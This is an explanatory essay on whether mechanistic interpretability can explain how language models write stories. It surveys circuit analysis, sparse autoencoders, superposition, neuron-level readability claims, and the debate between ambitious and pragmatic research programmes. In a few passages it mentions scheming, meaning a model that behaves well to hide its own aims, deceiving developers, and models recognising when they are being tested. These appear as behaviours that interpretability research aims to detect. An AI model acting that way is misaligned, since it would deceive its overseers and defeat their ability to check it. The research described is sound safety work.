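# Can mechanistic interpretability explain how language models tell stories? Standards of success and the evidence so far

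## What the field studies, and the question about stories

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that do it. Most of the work now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The field's best-known results explain small pieces of behaviour, such as how a model picks the right name to end a sentence, but people mostly ask these models for longer texts. Bill Benzon lists some of them in his blog post *What would it mean to understand how a large language model works?* (October 3, 2023): paragraphs, stories, histories, repair manuals and accounts of exotic astronomical objects. He asks whether anyone should expect the field to "eventually give us detailed accounts of such wonders".

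By "understand", Benzon meant what people ordinarily mean when they say they understand toasters, cars or moon rockets: they can design, diagnose and repair them well enough, though not perfectly. He doubted that language would be as easy to understand. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* runs to 1,860 pages, and it only describes sentences without explaining the mechanisms that produce them. Stories are more complex still. Yet when Benzon typed the word "Story" into ChatGPT, it produced a story about a girl named Lily in a village under a mountain range. He called the research long-term and open-ended and did not expect it to produce a complete grammar of stories, but he expected significant progress within five years, perhaps within two. The two-year period ended in October 2025.

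### How a prompt becomes a story

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the request "Write a story about a teacher." The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. A short story takes hundreds of these rounds. Stephen Wolfram describes the aim of each round as a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far. Benzon grants that this is technically true and finds it unhelpful, since a tale about Lily is an odd thing to call the natural continuation of the word "story". (ChatGPT has also had further training, on human feedback, that makes it answer requests.)

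Inside the model, every token position has a list of numbers attached to it, called its activation or hidden state. Each layer of the network adds something to that list. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the activation of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads contribute and $f_i^l$ is what its feed-forward part (often called the MLP) contributes. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into the probabilities for the next token. In the request above, the activation at "teacher" starts out as little more than the word itself. Several layers later it may also carry the information that this teacher is the subject of a story.

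A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, with one activation value per token. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a five-layer model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of very simple tales, in which some neurons specialise in a character's state and others in simple narrative conventions. The model is too small to learn long-range dependencies or much about the world, so these examples are about as simple as the stories.

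An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a character's name from a novel, "Mr Dursley", which the model processes as the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley". When a story first mentions him, one head records, at the position of "urs", that "D" came just before it. When a later sentence reaches "Mr D", a second head, called an induction head, finds that record and raises the probability of "urs". Together, the two heads help the model repeat the character's name. They form a small circuit, meaning a set of connected components that carry out a task.

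Neurons and heads are awkward units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that networks do not divide naturally into these units. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can describe. A feature is often a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, list several features relevant to fiction. One, in the model Llama-3.1-8B, is labelled "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences".

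The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It turns $h$ into a much longer list $f(h)$, rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that list, and in training tries to make

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(h)\|_1$$

as small as possible. The first term punishes a poor reconstruction. The second punishes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If it works, a sentence in which the teacher finally wins over a difficult class should switch on a handful of entries, perhaps including the one for personal growth, and leave thousands at zero. The labels come afterwards, from a person or another language model that looks at the texts on which each feature is most active.

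Researchers can test such findings with probes, ablation and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations, such as whether a story has stopped making sense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what changes. For example, a researcher could switch off the personal-growth feature and check whether the teacher still learns anything. Setting a component to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the resulting damage may be poor evidence of what the component normally does. Many researchers substitute an average value instead. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes. A researcher could average the activations over many requests for stories, subtract the average over matching requests for explanations,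 and add the difference while the model answers "Write an explanation about a teacher." If a plot appears, the direction has some control over storytelling.

### Where the programme came from

The vocabulary of features and circuits comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by researchers then at OpenAI who studied a network that classified images. They compared their position to that of the first people with microscopes. *Zoom In* makes three claims: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions; that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand; and that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which the essay calls universality. In one circuit, a neuron detects cars from windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

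Olah and colleagues called their three claims speculative and noted that the biologist Theodor Schwann had also made three claims about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. They admitted that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. It consisted of a couple of simple visual features, such as curve detectors, that they had seen in several networks. The first claim had problems too. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The network also had a clear car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spread "car" across a number of neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and guessed that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to undo superposition.

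The evidence for universality is still mixed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. On the same task, one run carried the answer in a single attention head and another needed five, yet their accuracies were nearly the same, at 99% and 97%. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), however, describes a small group of components that tracks how much text is left before a target length, and reports it in several models and on tasks as different as ending a tweet and formatting a table. Some parts seem to recur across models and others do not, so a researcher who has explained one model cannot tell in advance how much of the explanation will apply to another.

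In the passage of *Zoom In* that matters most for the question about stories, Olah and colleagues wrote that circuits are small enough to test rigorously, but that statements about circuits cover much less than statements about a whole model's behaviour. They thought that with enough effort researchers would be able to break the larger statements down into statements about circuits. Benzon is in effect asking whether researchers will be able to do this for a story.

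Chris Olah, the essay's lead author, also coined the name of the field, and people have argued about the word "mechanistic" ever since. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels of an image that mattered most to the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four current meanings. The strictest covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any description of a model's internals. The other two are social. Some people use the word for work from the community that formed around Olah's essays, much of which was drawn in by worries about AI safety, and others use it for any interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers in natural language processing had been training probes and analysing neurons for years before that community turned to language,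 and that some were annoyed to see their methods reinvented.

What counts as an answer to Benzon depends on which meaning is used. Rai and colleagues adopt the loose technical sense, so under their definition, showing that a model's activations differ between stories and manuals already counts as mechanistic interpretability. The strict sense requires evidence that the difference has a causal effect, and an explanation of storytelling would need that evidence.

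### Mary, John and the drink

The classic example of a causal explanation in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which was already small by 2022 standards. The model was given unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. A person could write a procedure for it in three lines: find all the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

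Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does something close to this. When the model reaches the second "John", a group of Duplicate Token Heads attends to the first "John" and records its position. At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use that record to shift the attention of a third group, the Name Mover Heads, away from both Johns. The Name Mover Heads copy whatever name they attend to, and the only one left is Mary. The groups mostly pass along the position of the first "John", somewhat like a pointer in a computer program, and the name itself plays a smaller part.

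To find all this, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They measured the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. They then ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the values along one chosen pathway with those from a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap between the scores shrank, the pathway mattered. After finding the heads that act directly on the output, they looked for the heads that fed into those, and so on towards the start of the sentence. They also tested each proposed role. If a Name Mover copies names, the name it attends to should rank near the top of its output. This happened more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

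The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average, 87% of the score gap remained. This was the most detailed account anyone had produced of how a model not built for the purpose handles a piece of natural language, and it is still the field's standard example.

The circuit was also incomplete, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. When they knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the score gap fell by only 5%, because eight other heads that normally did something else took over the copying. They also searched for combinations of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave most differently, and found differences of up to 3.09 points, compared with an original score gap of 3.56. The circuit leaves out the feed-forward parts of the network, although the model cannot do the task when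 all of them after the first layer are removed. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction based on the circuit. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, then repeating both names should confuse it. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. On passages of this kind, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. This is a decent test of understanding in Benzon's toaster sense, although they conceded that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

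Later work found that the 2022 circuit explains how GPT-2 small succeeds at the task much better than how it fails. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the 26 heads separately on sentences the model gets right and sentences it gets wrong. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. It usually corrected the model's errors, whereas an explanation of the model should reproduce them. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of head and position that the circuit had left out, agreement on errors in fresh sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss of agreement elsewhere.

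Researchers also need to know how far a circuit applies beyond the wording on which they found it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits that an automated method extracted from one version of the name task, with scores for how closely they follow the model on other versions. A circuit from plain two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 when a third person was added. The low score on the two-person sentences suggests that the automated method worked poorly even there, so this is weaker evidence against the original, handmade circuit than it looks. But the wording of a story changes in every sentence, so even a moderate loss from one phrasing to the next would add up.

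### From one name to a whole story

Liu and colleagues (2026) used 900 prompts to study storytelling inside models. One of them, "Write a story about a teacher", is paired with a prompt that asks for an explanation about a teacher, so only the kind of text requested differs. The story prompt looks as short and simple as the sentence about Mary and John, but it lacks almost everything that made the name task tractable.

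Researchers like the name task largely because it is easy to mark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) cites the single-token answer as a reason for choosing it. But "John gave a drink to" could also continue with "the", "his" or "everyone", and GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of only 49% on average. Wang and colleagues make the question precise by comparing two names and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. The teacher story has no such pair of tokens to compare. It could open with her name, the weather or a bell, and none of these is a wrong answer whose score researchers could subtract from the right one's.

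Length is another difficulty. The name circuit explains one prediction, but a story takes hundreds, each with the results of all the earlier ones as input. If the model happens to pick "retired" early on, that word changes the rest of the plot. Much of what makes the text a story, such as a quarrel in the second paragraph that matters in the fifth, is spread over many tokens. The pair of heads that completes "Dursley" explains well why the name stays the same once it has appeared, but not why the story has a Mr Dursley in it.

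Success is harder to define, too. Liu and colleagues measure narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a story, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is the average of three ratings: how prominent the characters and their experiences are, how clearly the events follow one another, and how vivid the world is. Two other language models provide the ratings, and their scores correlate with human ones at 0.83 or higher. The measure is workable and can distinguish the teacher's tale from the teacher's explanation. However, researchers have no agreed measure of whether a story is good or whether its ending follows from its beginning.

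Wang and colleagues also picked the name task because a simple procedure solves it, and then looked for that procedure in the model. Nobody has such a procedure for stories. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it is hard to write down a symbolic algorithm even for predicting the next token of ordinary text, whether one starts from the model's parts or from its behaviour. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which sets research problems for AI agents, lists the logic of stories (what must happen after "The detective found the final clue"?) among the open-ended questions with no established circuit to check an answer against. Research on human authors does not supply a procedure either. Sharkey and colleagues remark in a footnote that science has no mechanistic account of how people write.

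A last difference is that the model with the field's most famous circuit, GPT-2 small, cannot tell stories, which is what Benzon asked about. Liu and colleagues had to leave it out of their story-writing experiments because it could not reliably produce coherent text. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are much larger, though still small next to the models people use every day.

How serious all this is depends on what one wants from an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Researchers weigh these two aims very differently. Those who pursue complete reverse engineering want to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs, including requests for stories, and hope to do so by explaining all of a model's computation from its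 parts. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability would judge work on internals by how much it measurably helps with real problems, which may never require a full account of storytelling. Top-down analysis, which Benzon favours, begins with the stories and describes what the model does with them before anyone looks for the attention heads and features responsible.

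## The view that success means explaining the whole model

Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's lost source code from its binary, the compiled version that the machine runs. Chris Olah's circle approached language models the same way. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) compares the aim of this work to the way programmers "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the passage along with the hope behind it, which was to explain the safety problems of current models and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. For the story about a teacher, success would mean that a researcher could pick any word, such as "retired", and trace the computation that produced it without leaving anything important unexplained.

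By late 2025, some of the field had already turned to more practical goals, but Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the aim of explaining the whole model. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) says he wants "to fully understand how neural networks work". He admits that this might not be possible, but thinks the possible benefits justify trying.

### Why causes might carry over to new models

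Gao compares studying a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements. The programmer runs the program, prints a few values, guesses what went wrong and tries again. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Looking inside helps most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. Gao's example is scheming, where a model behaves well to hide its own aims. A milder case from fiction is a model that always ends its stories happily. It may have picked up the habit from children's books, or its later training may have discouraged sad endings. The stories would look the same either way, but a developer who wanted to change the habit would need to know which it was.

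Gao also argues that only an understanding of causes will last, because future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. He likens such methods to flipping settings in broken software until it happens to run. Someone who knows why a method works can check whether the reason still holds in the next model, or at least anticipate the failure. Understanding causes also helps predict how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs. The name circuit in GPT-2 small suggested that repeating both names would cause the model to make errors, and it did.

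This is hard to dispute as a point about causal knowledge in general, but it is less certain that circuits supply that kind of knowledge. The circuits that He and colleagues found differed from one training run to the next, so a list of heads may not carry over even to a retrained copy of the same model. Anything that does carry over would have to be more general. Gao hopes that small models will reveal recurring motifs, and that researchers would learn from an "interpretable GPT-1" how to build an interpretable GPT-2. That plan is reasonable, but most of it has not yet been carried out.

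One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* questions the goal itself, because models absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. Even someone with plenty of time and only one specific question to answer couldn't be certain of the answer without showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter gives the example of self-repair, as when backup heads take over in the name circuit. Researchers could settle for answers that are much better supported than outside tests allow, but the commenter sees little reason to call that work ambitious. Another commenter defends the long view, arguing that an approach is promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. The two largely agree on what to work on, since the first also wants the ambitious projects to continue.

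### What full success would require

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has given one of the more exact descriptions of the goal. Researchers first need a way to divide the model, or some behaviour of it, into parts. They should then be able to understand almost any randomly chosen part very well in isolation. Finally, they combine what they know about the parts into an understanding of the whole, and use it to answer questions such as whether the model is deceiving its developers.

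Greenblatt calls an understanding of part of a model "very good" if it accounts for 90% of the optimisation that training put into that part. For a whole model, it should let researchers build an AI that works as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute. He estimates that the explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. That is over a hundred times the length of *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*. Nobody would read it all, so being able to query it matters.

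Greenblatt complained that the field was far from explaining a whole model. Researchers chose the parts that were easiest to explain, and even then, when they replaced a part with what their explanation predicted, the model usually did worse than far smaller models. The well-known account of curve detectors in an image network recovered about half of the lost performance, which he guessed corresponded to well under 10% of the optimisation.

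The usual measure behind such figures is the loss, a number for how far off a model's predictions are. Researchers compare three versions of it:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{expl}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{mean}}$ is the loss after replacing a component's output with its average, and $L_{\text{expl}}$ is the loss after replacing it with whatever the explanation predicts. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between supporters and sceptics, the participants applied the measure to induction heads, which help a model finish "Mr Dursley". They expected that replacing such a head with a few lines of code that strictly repeat earlier patterns would recover perhaps 10 to 20% of the loss. The best case they could name was a head in GPT-2 small that makes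 the model less likely to repeat words. An explanation of that head recovered 77% of the loss, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40%.

Even 77% may be less impressive than it sounds, because the early gains on this scale are easy to make. Basic grammar and common words account for a large share of the scale. One participant pointed out that GPT-2 small is already most of the way from the averaged baseline to GPT-4. By the same rough estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, so the required score should be about 99%.

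Another participant was unconvinced. The difference between two models may lie in a few crucial places, and a good explanation could cover those while missing a lot elsewhere. Replacing a component also disturbs the rest of the network, so the test itself may cause some of the lost performance. Both points are fair, and the 99% is only a rough estimate. But the sceptic's worry seems right for stories, because GPT-2 small cannot write them. An explanation could therefore score very well on this scale and still leave out everything that makes storytelling possible.

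Gao accepts that current methods are far from meeting these standards. He proposes two tests. The first replaces activations with values simulated from their explanations, and the second checks that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Both require that the model perform no worse. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions that he and others can devise. He thinks this leaves the field plenty of room to measure progress, and he wants researchers to value rigour more than impressive-looking circuits.

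### Superposition, or three features in two neurons

The programme had trouble meeting Greenblatt's first requirement, a good way of dividing up the model. Superposition seemed to rule out neurons, the obvious choice of parts, because each feature would then correspond to a combination of them.

Suppose a model has two neurons and needs to keep track of dragons, trains and weddings. It can assign each one a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

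$$d_{\text{dragon}} = (1, 0), \quad d_{\text{train}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_{\text{wedding}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The model checks for a feature by taking the dot product of its activation with that feature's direction. If the text mentions only a dragon, the result is 1 for "dragon" and −½ for the other two, and the model can ignore negative values. If the dragon is on a train, the results for "dragon" and "train" are both ½, which is weaker but still usable. If the dragon gets married on the train, the three directions cancel out and the model detects none of the features.

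In general, if feature $i$ is present with strength $x_i$, reading feature $j$ gives

$$d_j \cdot h = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

where the sum is interference from all the other features. It stays small if few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the trick could save a network a great deal of space. For the researcher it is a nuisance. In the example, the first neuron changes its value for dragons, trains and weddings alike, and nobody could name its job by looking at it alone.

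Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the original directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers trained one on a small language model. A human rater who did not know which were which scored the learned features far above the model's neurons, whose median score was 0 out of 14. After results like this, much of the field switched from studying neurons to studying learned features.

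A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations it rewrites, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the whole model. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting just one of the best sparse autoencoders then available usually made a language model as bad at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires several of them at once. Gao replied that he basically agreed with measuring the damage this way. Even a perfect explanation of the features would therefore still explain a much weaker model, which would probably also be worse at telling stories.

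### Training models that are easier to read

Gao's answer was to train a network in which each neuron connects to only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), he and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to zero during training. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then pruned the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with a similar loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

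Gao compares these circuits with the one for Mary and John, whose 26 heads have 64 channels each. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one fully in a day. The comparison slightly favours the new method, as Gao acknowledges, because his team built models to be readable, while Wang and colleagues had to work with GPT-2 small as it was. The team also trained "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one.

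He also concedes that neurons or connections picked at random from the sparse models are much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits. By Greenblatt's standard, the randomly picked parts are the more important test. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. One of the pairs of sparse and dense models it compared was trained on SimpleStories, a collection of simple stories, so the evidence does include models trained on stories. Even so, knowing what one connection does is a long way from knowing why a story ends as it does.

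### Cammarata's claim that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on neurons by mistake. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the evidence that had convinced them of superposition. If the network in *Zoom In* had hidden "car" among its dog neurons, some later part of the network should have read it back out, and he now says that nothing does. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

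He blames the messy late layers of that network, InceptionV1, on ordinary faults in its architecture and on weak tools. After he retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, a neuron covered a broader concept, such as cars of every kind, and in larger ones it split into neurons for particular cars. Superposition would instead predict that a neuron in a small network responds to unrelated things.

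He thinks most of what looks like a jumble is a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from its original one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count the poles of neurons. A neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its own value and adds the result to the activation, so when its value is negative, it subtracts a multiple of the list. The positive and negative sides are the neuron's two poles, and they can have different jobs. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.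 In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The 1.7% and 90% figures can't be compared directly because the models, tools and criteria all changed. The unit changed too, since a neuron with two unrelated poles can now count as two tidy items. The score also depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds faintly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these belong to the same function is a matter of judgement. The tool also used only earlier text, so it missed that several of this neuron's seemingly unrelated activations predicted "boat" as the next word. Cammarata examined small samples more closely and, based on strong activations, puts the share of items that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and asks readers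 to treat any such score as a rough guide.

### Testing the neurons

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. To test how many neurons matter at any moment, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of each token's expert activations to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

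They then worked out what each neuron's strong activations do by tracing which earlier neurons drive them and which later ones use the neuron's output. They grouped these activations into modes, which are sets that play the same role in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that far outweighed the rest. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The paper includes random directions as a baseline, because an arbitrary direction might also appear to have one main role under enough analysis. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

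AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them for other models to use. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, and a passage about Denver is easier to tell from a random web page than from a passage about Salt Lake City. In a harder test, the judge predicted a neuron's values token by token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

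The 73% figure bears most directly on Greenblatt's complaint because it comes from using an explanation in place of the thing it explains. The 2.9% figure has attracted more attention, but it shows only that the weak activations contribute little on average. That test kept the true values of the strong activations, whether or not anyone understood them.

Other researchers have found support for parts of the case. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel. It adds "John"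 to the output in both cases, so the pairing is less arbitrary than it seems. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The claim of sparsity looks weaker when more models are tested. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of dense models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the test includes the shared expert, which handles every token and which Goodfire had left untouched. The original rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%, although a better ranking lowers this to 12%.

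The essay drew strong but mixed reactions. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, mentions one researcher who called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far.

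Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 90% figure, because the two may measure different things. Cammarata counts the poles whose main function a person can name. A neuron has thousands of weights, and a label such as "Colorado" explains very little about most of them. Someone could name nearly every neuron well and still explain only a tiny fraction of the computation.

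### From readable neurons to an explained story

If Cammarata is right about the neurons, researchers could study the model itself without first training a second network to translate it. That would remove a serious obstacle, and Greenblatt's first requirement would be much closer to being met for one large class of parts. But neurons are only one class, and without attention heads a model could not keep a character's name the same from one page to the next, let alone return to a quarrel from the second paragraph.

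The activations that pass between layers may also be harder to read than the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata that neurons probably don't use superposition, but thinks something like it occurs in these activations, where the need for compression is much greater. Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, expects to need different tools for neurons, attention and the activations between layers, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. On either view, a complete list of neuron descriptions would leave much of the model unexplained.

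The number of neurons involved also makes a full explanation difficult. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 500-token story written by the largest Gemma 3 model involves 143 million neuron activations, many of them from the same neurons, since the model has only about 1.3 million. A researcher could look up each neuron and learn that it concerns schools, or regret, or the word "boat". To explain why the teacher retires, they would also need to know which activations made the difference and how they worked together. Shone and Dunlap found that even a single fact usually depends on many neurons, though most of them stand for something related to it, and a turn in a plot probably depends on at least as many.

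testingthewaters suggests a simple test for any such explanation: does it say more about what the model will do than the prompt does? If the prompt is "Write a story about a teacher", the news that a neuron for teachers has fired adds nothing. A description that predicted the retirement before the model had written it would pass. Goodfire's tests ask whether a description predicts the neuron, which is a necessary step, but they do not ask whether a set of descriptions predicts the text. Cammarata does say that he mostly understands one whole network, the retrained InceptionV1. Its job is to look at a picture and name what is in it.

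## The view that success means solving practical problems

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer pursued complete reverse engineering, the goal Gao defended four days later. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and seven colleagues explain that they now work on problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to arrive safely. They measure progress by whether a method achieves something on existing models. In an appendix, they ask whether this is just giving up, begin their answer with "Maybe?", and concede that in a strictly technical sense it is.

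By this standard, the value of an explanation of the story about a teacher depends on how useful it is. If a developer wants fewer happy endings and can get them by adjusting one direction in the activations, the developer doesn't need to explain the millions of neuron activations behind the word "retired". Similarly, many people can repair a toaster without knowing much about the physics of the heating wire. Benzon's idea of understanding was similar to this view.

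### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Part of the reason was that the models had changed. By 2025 they showed behaviour that safety researchers had mostly only theorised about, such as recognising when someone is testing them. It appears in large models that use tools and write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Most interpretability methods work poorly on these models. The software picks each token of the reasoning partly by chance, and the standard methods for tracing influence through a model's arithmetic don't work across a random choice. The same problem arises when researchers try to explain a whole story.

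The Google DeepMind team was also disappointed with the methods. It lists obstacles that years of work had not removed, including superposition and the kind of self-repair seen in the name circuit. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how a smaller error affected what the tool could do, and a perfect reconstruction, which would have been wonderful, seemed very unlikely.

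Greenblatt objected that scores of this kind were too low. The DeepMind team came to doubt that these scores were the right thing to measure, and it now thinks ambitious reverse engineering should be judged by its performance on practical tasks, like any other approach. This is probably its sharpest disagreement with Gao, whose tests check whether an explanation matches the network.

In a footnote to the post, the team pictures a network as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main qualitative features of the model's behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which also matter for performance. The team thinks the field's successes came from the legible structure, and it is willing to leave the tail unexplained. It adds that the change of course doesn't depend on this picture being right.

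### Picking a problem

In Google DeepMind's plan, a focused project begins with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would leave people better prepared for AGI if it were reached. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can't work on it directly. Instead, they choose a proxy task that they can attempt on a current model and that gives a clear result. They test this choice by asking whether success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. They should also favour problems that suit their skills. For people who have spent years working with activations, these are often problems where standard fixes, such as better training data, are likely to fail.

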